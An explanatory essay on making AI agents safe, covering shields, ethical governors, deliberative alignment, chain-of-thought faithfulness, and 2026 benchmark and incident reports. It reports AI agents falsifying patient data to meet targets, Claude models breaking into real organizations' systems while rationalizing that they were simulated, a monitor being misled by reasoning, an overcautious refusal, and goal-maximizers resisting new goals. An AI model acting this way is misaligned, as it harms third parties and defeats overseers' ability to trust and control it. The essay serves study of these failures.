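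A shield that looks further ahead can catch such dangers sooner, but the computation soon becomes slow. Yang and colleagues compiled the logic program into a circuit and measured how the circuit grew with each extra step of lookahead.

| Steps ahead | Sensors needed | Circuit size | Time per evaluation | Violations (normalized) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 116 | 0.01 s | 0.82 |
| 2 | 12 | 1,073 | 0.08 s | 0.65 |
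| 3 | 24 | 8,246 | 0.66 s | 0.57 |
| 4 | 40 | 373,676 | 27.39 s | Not reported |

A check that looks two steps ahead takes little computation and prevents many more violations than one that looks a single step ahead. A four-step check is too slow for any moving robot, even though the policy it checks may need only milliseconds to choose an action.

A shield on one agent can also affect the agents around it. Chatterji and Acar (2024), in *Think Smart, Act SMARL!*, used probabilistic logic shields in games such as the stag hunt, where two players do best if both hunt a stag but a player who hunts one alone does badly. Here "safe" can mean following any rule, including a rule to cooperate. When only one player had a shield, the other player's behaviour still changed significantly. This could be useful on public roads, where no single company can put a shield on every car.

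### Governors and ethical layers

Other designers have used logical checks to enforce ethical and legal rules. Around 2009, Ronald Arkin and colleagues at the Georgia Institute of Technology built a prototype "ethical governor" for armed robots. They named it after the device that keeps a steam engine from running too fast.

The governor sits between the software that proposes an action and the hardware that carries it out, and its designers noted that it could work on a purely reactive robot. It first converts sensor data into logical statements, such as "the target is close to a cultural landmark." It then permits lethal force only if no prohibition applies, at least one rule of engagement requires force, and the expected harm to civilians is acceptable given the target's military importance. When it withholds force, it reports the rule responsible so that an operator or a planner can respond.

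Arkin's team tested the governor on a simulated aircraft whose controller proposed attacking every enemy it identified. When the aircraft found soldiers at a funeral in a cemetery, the governor blocked the attack because of a rule protecting cultural sites. In another test, a convoy was close to a hospital, an apartment building and a taxi. The governor found a way to attack that spared both buildings but might kill the people in the taxi. The permitted level of civilian harm for that target was above zero, so the governor allowed the attack. These tests show that the program applied its rules, but not that a real aircraft could tell soldiers from mourners, which the designers assumed would become possible.

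A governor that only judges proposed attacks can't make a robot rescue someone. Bremner and colleagues wanted a robot that would also act when doing nothing would let a person come to harm. Their ethical layer simulates the outcome of each task that the robot's controller suggests. If every task would leave a person too close to danger, a planner adds three more, each sending the robot to a point on the person's path. A logical module then chooses among all the tasks, and a recorder stores the reasons for the choice.

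The module uses Asimov's laws as a test set of ethical rules. It compares tasks first by how close they leave the person to danger, then by whether they carry out the person's order, and then by the danger to the robot. An earlier version of the system used a formula to combine such measures into a single score, which made its decisions hard to understand and verify.

The tests used two small humanoid robots, one of which played the human. The arena contained a dangerous object and a safe one.

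| Situation | What the ethical robot did |
|---|---|
| Its own goal was the dangerous object | Went to the safe object instead |
| The human ordered it to the dangerous object | Obeyed |
| The human walked towards the dangerous object | Blocked the human's path, then went to the safe object |
| The human did so after ordering the robot there too | Blocked the human's path, then obeyed |
| As in the third test, with an extra rule favouring early arrival | Waited on the path and stopped the human closer to the danger |

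Each result comes from a single trial, which Bremner and colleagues describe as representative of several. The robot also had advantages it would lack outside the laboratory. Cameras tracked every position, and the "human" always walked in a straight line towards an object and stopped when the robot came within half a metre. The "human" moved at about 2 centimetres per second, half the robot's speed. The layer updated its choice about once a second, which was ample at that pace, but a person walking normally would have crossed the arena in two or three seconds.

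The researchers also used a model checker to prove that the module followed its order of priorities. Each proof took less than a minute with two tasks to choose from, but with three they gave up after a week. They then added assumptions about how tasks compare, such as that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C, but each proof still took between 64 and 76 hours. Bremner and colleagues considered three tasks enough because the planner adds three, but in the rescue tests the robot was choosing among five.

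*Breaking Up with Normatively Monolithic Agency with GRACE* (Jahn, Muskalla and colleagues, 2026) proposes a more general design that can be placed around almost any agent, including one built on a language model. A Moral Module determines which kinds of action are permitted. The original agent then picks a specific action of a permitted kind, and a Guard checks the choice before it takes effect. The Moral Module uses a deontic logic in which some reasons can outweigh others, and a human adviser or committee can correct the module case by case.

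The main example is a therapy assistant that starts with two rules: protect sensitive data and follow the patient's wishes. The second takes priority. When a patient reveals where they are going and that they intend to hurt themselves, only the rule protecting their location applies, so the assistant does nothing. The adviser objects that it should have reported the risk, and the Moral Module adds a rule requiring this and ranks it above privacy.

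The patient then asks the assistant not to intervene. The new rule supports reporting the risk, the older rule supports respecting the patient's wish, and neither has priority. GRACE permits both and leaves the choice to the original agent. Jahn and colleagues see this as an advantage, because a neural network may judge the actual danger better than a fixed rule could. But it also means the logic gives no protection in the hardest case, unless somebody has foreseen the conflict and settled it.

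GRACE has two proof-of-concept versions, one for reinforcement learning and one for language models. Jahn and colleagues have not yet measured how reliably the full design follows its rules or how much it slows the agent down.

| Design | What the logical part judges | If no proposed action is acceptable | Tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arkin's governor | A proposed attack | It withholds force and reports why | Simulated aircraft |
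| Bremner and colleagues' layer | Simulated outcomes of several tasks | It generates new tasks | Five demonstrations with robots |
| GRACE | Which kinds of action are permitted | The Guard blocks the action and may suggest another | Worked example and two proofs of concept |

### Reactive rules inside a logic

All these designs keep the acting part and the logical part separate. Kowalski and Sadri (1996), in *Towards a unified agent architecture that combines rationality with reactivity*, showed that a single logic can express both. They borrowed the integrity constraint from databases, where it is a sentence that the contents must always satisfy, and treated reactive rules as constraints on what an agent observes and does.

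In their example, an agent has the goal of maintaining security. Its knowledge base defines that goal as follows:

maintain-security ← for every time T, (intruder at T → do(self, raise-alarm, T))

To pursue the goal, the agent replaces it with its definition, which leaves the sentence in brackets. This sentence is the reactive rule "if there is an intruder, raise the alarm." A designer can make this replacement before the agent starts and install only the rule. The agent then reacts to intruders without any record of why, but the designer can still trace the rule back to its purpose. The method fails for some goals, such as those whose definitions refer back to the goal itself.

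In each cycle, the agent records what it observes, applies its constraints to the new observations, continues reasoning for a fixed number of steps, and then acts. If it has not finished reasoning, it resumes in the next cycle. An agent with only simple reactive rules needs very few steps, while one with goals and a large knowledge base can spend many cycles on a plan, so the difference between reactive and deliberative agents becomes a matter of degree.

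Fixing the number of reasoning steps per cycle keeps the agent from freezing while it thinks, but its response may still come too late. If the agent needs 50 steps to establish that a visitor is an intruder and performs 20 per cycle, it cannot sound the alarm until the third cycle. A designer who needs a guaranteed response time has to limit how much reasoning a safety rule may require. Kowalski and Sadri note that some earlier systems did this.

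### Who gains from the compromise

A defender of reactive agents can point out that TempestPy calculates every risk before training begins, so the shield only has to look up the results in a table. A policy combined with such a table makes no predictions when it acts, so the combination is still a reactive agent, and its designers can prove that it meets its specification. This counts against the claim that nobody can show a reactive agent to be safe.

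A defender of logic can answer that the policy contributes nothing to that proof. In the test with the patrolling opponent, the policy that learned without a shield kept getting caught. The protection came from a formal property, a model and a calculation, which all belong to the logical tradition.

Both sides are right about shields, because one describes the agent while it runs and the other describes how people made it safe. The ethical layer on Bremner and colleagues' robot gives clearer support to deliberation. It simulates the future about once a second, so the robot predicts consequences as it acts, even if everything beneath the layer is a reflex.

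The designs also differ in how easily people can change the rules. A shield stored as a table must be recalculated to add a prohibition, which is the usual weakness of reactive agents. Arkin's governor stores prohibitions as separate sentences, so an operator can switch a mission's rules on or off without rebuilding anything. Two people must approve any change to the laws of war in its permanent memory.

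### The model and the translation

Neither the policy nor the logic can supply a correct model of the world. In the racing game, the rejecting shield applied its rule correctly but made matters worse, because the rule ignored the car's inertia. Pranger and Könighofer's grid worlds avoid this problem because the software generates the model and the environment from the same description, so the two always match, but nobody can generate a real street or hospital ward that way.

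The logical checks also depend on correctly translating observations and actions into symbols. For the grid worlds, this translation is automatic. Elsewhere, TempestPy's users have to write the function that maps observations to states of the model, and if it returns the wrong state, the shield looks up the wrong risks. GRACE has the same problem with actions. When the therapy assistant proposes to call a number, the Guard has to determine whether the call counts as reporting a risk, which depends on whose number it is. Jahn and colleagues accept that in some settings such a check can only be probabilistic.

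Translation is especially hard for agents that run on language models, because they can do the same thing in many ways. A checker can easily recognise that `rm paper.tex` deletes a file. But the agent could also write a script that works out the file's name as it runs, or use another program to clean up the folder. No method can predict the effects of every possible program. A cautious checker would block whatever it could not translate, including many harmless scripts.

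A low error rate may not be enough either. If an agent issues 10,000 commands, 20 of them harmful, a checker that misclassifies 1% of commands would block nearly all of the harmful ones, along with about 100 harmless ones. Five out of six alarms would be false, and a person reviewing the blocked commands might soon start approving them without looking.

This calculation also assumes that the errors are random. They may not be if the agent learns from rewards, because the checker blocks the harmful commands it recognises but lets through those it mistranslates. If harmful commands help the agent finish its task, training will reinforce the ones that the checker misses.

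## Language models that reason before they act

No checker can translate everything a language model might do into logical terms, so the safety of an agent built on a language model depends heavily on how the model chooses its actions. Some models go straight from a request to an answer or an action, while others first write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought.

A language model that answers at once resembles a reactive agent, because its trained neural network turns the current input into an output without having to work out what that output will do. A model that reasons in writing can describe the situation, list its options and predict where each would lead, and each sentence it writes becomes part of the input for the next. This is deliberation in ordinary language, but it lacks the guarantees of proof because the model can start from true premises and write a conclusion that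 does not follow.

The resemblance to a reactive agent is not exact either. *Therefore I am. I Think* (Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues, 2026) cites research showing that Anthropic's model Claude plans rhyming words before it completes a line of poetry. A network can therefore prepare for later steps without writing a plan down, so a model that shows no reasoning may still have some foresight.

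### Training a model to apply written rules

OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) introduced a way to make a model reason about safety rules before it answers. Earlier training methods used such rules only to label or score example answers, and the model had to infer the rules from the examples. The new method teaches the text of the rules directly:

1. OpenAI trains a reasoning model to be helpful, without any safety data.
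2. It puts the relevant safety rules into the model's prompt, collects the model's reasoning and answers, and uses a second model that knows the rules to filter out poor ones.
3. It deletes the rules from the prompts and trains the model to produce the same reasoning and answers. The model now has to recall the rules.
4. It continues with reinforcement learning, in which the second model rewards answers that follow the rules.

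In one published example, a user encoded a request for help evading the police in a simple cipher. The model o1 decoded the request, recalled the rule against helping people break the law, and refused.

OpenAI compared o1 with three models that answered without such reasoning: GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. The tests included jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training, and harmless requests that look harmful. o1 did better on both, which matters because a model could pass the jailbreak tests by refusing everything. However, o1 differed from the other models in more than its safety training, so we can't tell from this comparison how much the reasoning contributed.

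*Reasoning over Boundaries* (2025) gives more direct evidence, because it compares a model with and without added reasoning. In its three-step procedure, the model reasons about rules for behaviour and rules for safety, then revises the whole answer. Leaving out any one step lowered the model's performance, and leaving out all three lowered it most. The benefit may extend from conversation to action. *STAR-S* (2026) trained a model to reason about safety rules in single exchanges, and the model then behaved more safely in tests of tool use.

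The training does not make a model's behaviour consistent. In *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, Pathmanathan and Huang (2026) used seven reasoning models to teach six student models and collected eight answers to each harmful prompt. In a significant share of the cases where a student's single answer was unsafe, more than half of the eight were safe. Unlike a table of rules, which always gives the same action for the same input, these students could refuse a request and then comply with an identical one.

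The unsafe answers resembled the student's behaviour before its safety training. Pathmanathan and Huang therefore compared the student's internal state with that of its earlier version and picked the answer for which the two differed most. On average, this cut the rate of successful attacks by 28.2%, 31.3% and 35.4% on three sets of jailbreaks, but it also lowered scores by 7.6% on a mathematics test and 11.4% on a general knowledge test.

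Reasoning about rules can also make a model overcautious. *Reasoning Structure Matters for Safety Alignment of Reasoning Models* (2026) describes a case in which a model trained this way refused a harmless request because it contained the word "weed". A single case can't show how common the problem is, and OpenAI's results for o1 suggest the opposite effect.

*On Deliberative Alignment* raises a more basic objection about the rules. The essay accepts that the method works well against jailbreaks, but argues that it only corrects mistakes within a fixed written framework, and that better reasoning helps a model do the wrong thing if its aims conflict with that framework. A reader comments that a rule such as "don't do X" doesn't specify what to do when an action has a small chance of causing X, or when every option breaks some rule. Shields handle the first case with a risk threshold, and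 the aircraft program Ethan handled the second with a ranking. A model trained on written rules has to use its own judgement when the rules don't cover a case.

### Whether the written reasoning determines the action

One of the main advantages of a deliberative agent is that people can inspect its reasons, but this helps only if those reasons produced the action. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) calls an explanation faithful if it correctly describes the causes of the model's output. Reasoning can be unfaithful even when it reads well. Some researchers have tested for this by planting a hint in a question and checking whether the model mentions using it. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (Jia and Mu, 2026) cites a finding that reasoning models mention relying on such hints less than 20% of the time.

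Jia and Mu tested the written steps themselves. They took problems that a model had solved correctly in at least three steps, altered one step, deleted everything after it and had the model continue from there. If the model still reached the right answer, the altered step had not determined the result. These are the figures for Gemma-2-9B, a fairly small model:

| Type of problem | Normal accuracy | Wrong answers after an altered step |
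|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 86.5% | 3.9% |
| General knowledge | 74.8% | 22.3% |
| Hard reasoning | 57.9% | 40.9% |

The tests had altered the written steps in different ways, so Jia and Mu repeated the number changes on harder arithmetic problems. The rate of wrong answers rose from 3.9% to 64.5%. The model's answers depended on its written steps when problems were hard, but mostly not when they were easy. A second model showed the same pattern, while one trained specifically to reason was less affected by the altered steps.

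In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) found something similar in two much larger models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B. They trained simple classifiers, called probes, to predict a model's final answer from the numbers inside its network. On easy questions, the probes could identify the answer long before the written reasoning revealed it. On difficult science questions, the reasoning looked more genuine. When a model backtracked, what the probes detected also tended to change.

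Esakkiraja and colleagues studied a choice closer to an agent's work, whether to use a tool. A probe could usually predict what each of two small reasoning models would do before the model had written a word. Given one case where the model later used a tool and one where it didn't, the probe ranked them correctly over 90% of the time. The researchers then altered each model's internal numbers to push it towards the opposite choice. At the strongest setting, this reversed between 11% and 79% of decisions, depending on the model and test.

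The model's written reasoning often rationalized the reversal. In one case, a user asked for a song, but the only available tool set the volume. The unaltered model wrote that it could not play music. After the alteration, the model reasoned that it should set the volume to 100. Someone who read only that passage would look for a mistake in the reasoning, but the cause was the researchers' change to the network.

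A model's written reasoning can also omit the factor that decided its action. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) reports cases in which nobody could have predicted the action from the reasoning, even though the reasoning contained no false explanation. Still, the research gives reason to read it. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) notes earlier findings that reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to perform well. A long and difficult plan is therefore more likely to appear in the text than a simple decision to run a harmful command.

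Jia and Mu are pessimistic about hard tasks as well, because a model that follows a faulty reasoning step may go wrong before any monitor can intervene. But if the agent has to wait for approval before acting, a monitor has time to read the faulty step.

### The case against foresight

An agent that predicts harm can avoid it, which has so far counted in favour of deliberation. But prediction also lets an agent discover harmful ways to reach its goal. A planner whose goal mentioned only the temperature might start a fire to raise it, which a thermostat will never do. On this view, an agent that cannot plan may be safer than one that can, which reverses the assumption behind the original dispute.

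Shah (2019) argues in *AI safety without goal-directed behavior* that a highly intelligent agent does not have to maximize a utility function, which means giving every outcome a score and picking the actions with the best expected score. In Shah's view, a program can select actions without searching through them and scoring their consequences. Many writers on AI risk had assumed that a highly intelligent agent must be a maximizer. Such an agent could have a reason to stop people from giving it a new goal, because it would then fail to achieve the old one.

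Shah's alternatives are not all reactive, though. One is an agent that uses common sense to interpret instructions in ordinary language. Another is a collection of limited services, perhaps including a planner trained to make good plans for the next hour. So Shah is arguing against pursuing a single goal over the long term, not against planning. Shah also expected that advanced AI would probably be goal-directed by default, because such systems are economically efficient, and did not claim to know how to build the alternatives.

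Wei Dai, replying to the essay, was roughly equally pessimistic about both approaches and listed three advantages of agents with goals. Researchers already have a theory of such agents, which might one day allow rigorous reasoning about their safety. The agents are efficient without further work, so competition may push other designs towards them. They may also depend less on human overseers, whom others can manipulate and whose values can drift. Shah answered that an informal solution might be good enough, that a system with a chance of causing catastrophe is less efficient than it looks, and that goals come from people too. Dai replied that a goal could refer to what idealized people would want, which might avoid some human failings. Shah accepted that such an agent could solve those problems and that it was unclear whether the alternatives could.

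In another exchange, Adrià Garriga-Alonso described logical reasoning systems as the standard example of AI without goals, since their only task is to prove or disprove statements. Shah agreed, but pointed out that if someone asks such a system which action would maximize some quantity and then takes that action, the resulting behaviour is goal-directed.

Steven Byrnes proposed an oracle, a system that answers questions from its model of the world but never models the effects of its own answers. Byrnes argued that it could not deceive or manipulate anyone, because both require predicting how people will respond.

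That conclusion is too strong for a system that learns from rewards, because training can find a harmful strategy and store it as a habit. Suppose a cleaning robot learns by Q-learning and earns a point for each piece of dirt it picks up. During practice, it happens to knock over a plant, which earns nothing, and then collects ten points for the soil. If the run ends there and later rewards count for 0.9 of their value with each step of delay, the table gives knocking over the plant a value of

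0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9

On a clean floor, waiting one step and then knocking over the plant is worth only 0.9 × 9 = 8.1, so the trained robot knocks over the plant whenever the floor is clean. It makes no predictions when it acts, because the search already happened during training. Similarly, an oracle rewarded for pleasing its users could learn to flatter them without modelling their reactions.

A planner can still do harm in more ways than a reactive agent can, because it is not limited to strategies that training rewarded. But it can also refuse a task, as Weld and Etzioni's softbot does when it finds no safe way to free disk space.

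*A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2025) tested how well language-model agents resist such plans. Each of its 40 scenarios gives an agent a job, written rules and a performance target that it cannot honestly meet, or can meet more easily by breaking the rules. One version of each scenario orders the agent to achieve the result, and the other only makes clear that the result is desirable. A panel of AI judges decided whether each run contained an intentional violation.

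In one scenario, an agent had to recruit at least 50 eligible patients a day for a clinical trial, but only 30 qualified. With no evidence, the model Minimax-M2.7 decided that 25 other patients' test results were probably data entry errors and replaced them with values that made those patients eligible. A simple program that invited everyone on the eligible list would have missed the target without harming anyone.

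| Model | Violations when the result was desirable | Violations when the result was an order |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 25.0% | 17.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 45.0% | 42.5% |
| Grok-4.20 | 56.4% | 69.2% |

Nine of the 12 models tested broke the rules in at least a quarter of their runs. All 12 can plan, so planning alone does not explain why their violation rates ranged from zero to more than half. Ignorance of the rules does not explain it either, because when Li and colleagues later asked models to judge their own runs, the models often rated their own actions as wrong. Opus 4.7 had no violations, but with only 40 scenarios, that result is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 9%.

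### Four incidents in 2026

Opus 4.7 soon looked worse outside the laboratory. In July, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed that Claude models had broken into the systems of three organizations during security tests. Anthropic added a fourth incident in September and published a detailed assessment. The models were told to retrieve a secret from a practice target and that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. Their instructions did not list the systems they were allowed to attack.

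| Model | What it did | How its reasoning described the target |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a harmful software package that real systems installed | Simulated |
| An internal research model | Broke into an unrelated organization's system | Simulated, until it recognized a real company |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Downloaded and altered a real company's user data | Real, but part of the exercise |
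| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into another organization's system and changed its settings | Part of the exercise |

In July, Anthropic attributed the incidents mainly to the configuration error, because the models had apparently believed that their targets were part of a simulation. By September, it had concluded that it had relied too heavily on what the models wrote. It also blamed recklessness in pursuit of the task and biased reasoning, in which the models interpreted the evidence in ways that justified continuing.

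Mythos 5 was able to recognize signs of a real system, but it rarely drew the right conclusion while it had a task to finish. The clearest evidence came from a test in which Anthropic gave separate copies of the model each tool result the original had received, without the history of the task. The copies judged 79% of the results to be signs of a real system, while the original did so for about 1% in its reasoning during the incident.

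Recognizing that its target might be real did not necessarily stop the model. Anthropic reran it from just before it committed to publishing the package, and added signs that the internet was real. The model then acknowledged that its target might be real in 88% of runs, up from about 11%, but it acted outside the test environment in about 45% of runs with or without the added signs. A plain statement that the system was on the public internet did stop it from publishing the package by its original route, although in 22% of those runs it looked for a simulated alternative.

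Reminders quickly became less effective. Mythos 5 stopped 90% of the time when the last item in its context was a message restricting it to the systems named in its task, but only 40% of the time when that message came three turns earlier. By contrast, a constraint in Weld and Etzioni's planner applies equally to every step of a plan, however long ago the user wrote it.

More deliberation did not solve the problem. The internal research model reasoned at great length about whether the internet was real and ran experiments to find out, but it decided that it was inside a replica of the entire internet. It reached the same conclusion in 75% of reruns. Copies of the model that saw the evidence piece by piece judged 66% of it to indicate a real system, compared with 31% in the original reasoning. The model eventually recognized a real company and stopped, but it stopped in only 5.5% of reruns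 from that moment.

These failures resemble the valid proofs from false premises that classical systems could produce. But the designer of a classical planner usually supplies its model of the world, which the planner's goal cannot change. A language model forms its picture of the situation in the same stream of reasoning that it uses to pursue the task, so the task can influence what it treats as true. Anthropic also examined Mythos 5's internal state with interpretability tools and found hints of doubts that the model never wrote down, but considers that evidence inconclusive.

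Opus 4.7, by contrast, recognized that its target was a real company but assumed that it had permission, and it questioned this in only 1.5% of reruns. When Anthropic added a notice that access was forbidden, the share of runs in which the model touched the company's system fell from about 69% to 23%, and a more forceful note from the operator reduced it to zero. A planner can therefore obey a stated prohibition but fail to check whether it has permission when no prohibition is stated. The model's response to explicit rules may help explain its perfect score in the tests by Li and colleagues, where the instructions set out the rules.

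The incidents support part of the case against foresight. Mythos 5 took nearly 1,900 actions, and an agent that could not pursue a plan through many obstacles would probably have made no progress. But the same models often stopped when they had an unambiguous description of the situation or a clear prohibition. They also needed a way to stop. When Anthropic told the research model that it could end a task that had become impossible, it did so in every rerun within four turns of losing its original target. The early version of Opus 4.6 had tried to give up during the incident, but the command did not work. It tried seven more times and attacked someone else's system between attempts.

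Reading the models' reasoning would not have been a reliable safeguard. One of Anthropic's monitors flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions when it was shown the reasoning, compared with about 50% when the reasoning was removed, because the model's claims about a simulation misled the monitor too. The monitor did catch the research model's incident, but probably only because that model had noticed the harm and written about it.

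Newer models did better in a simulated version of the test, in which an automated examiner tried to provoke misconduct. Claude Opus 5 took a severely harmful action in 31% of runs and Claude Mythos 5.1 in 33%, compared with 82% for Mythos 5. The newer models took such actions only after writing that their surroundings were simulated. Because they were right about that, Anthropic is cautious about what the figures imply for real systems.

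Training seems to account for some of the improvement. One set of training exercises included impossible tasks and rewarded the model for accepting failure. Anthropic left these exercises out of Mythos 5's training and now regards leaving them out as a mistake. A version trained with more of them averaged 2.8 on a ten-point scale of biased reasoning, compared with 4.1 for the released model. These are Anthropic's findings about its own models, and it has given METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, access to investigate independently.

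Anthropic believes none of the four incidents would have happened if the test environments had been cut off from the internet as intended. Cutting off access would have worked regardless of what the models concluded about where they were.
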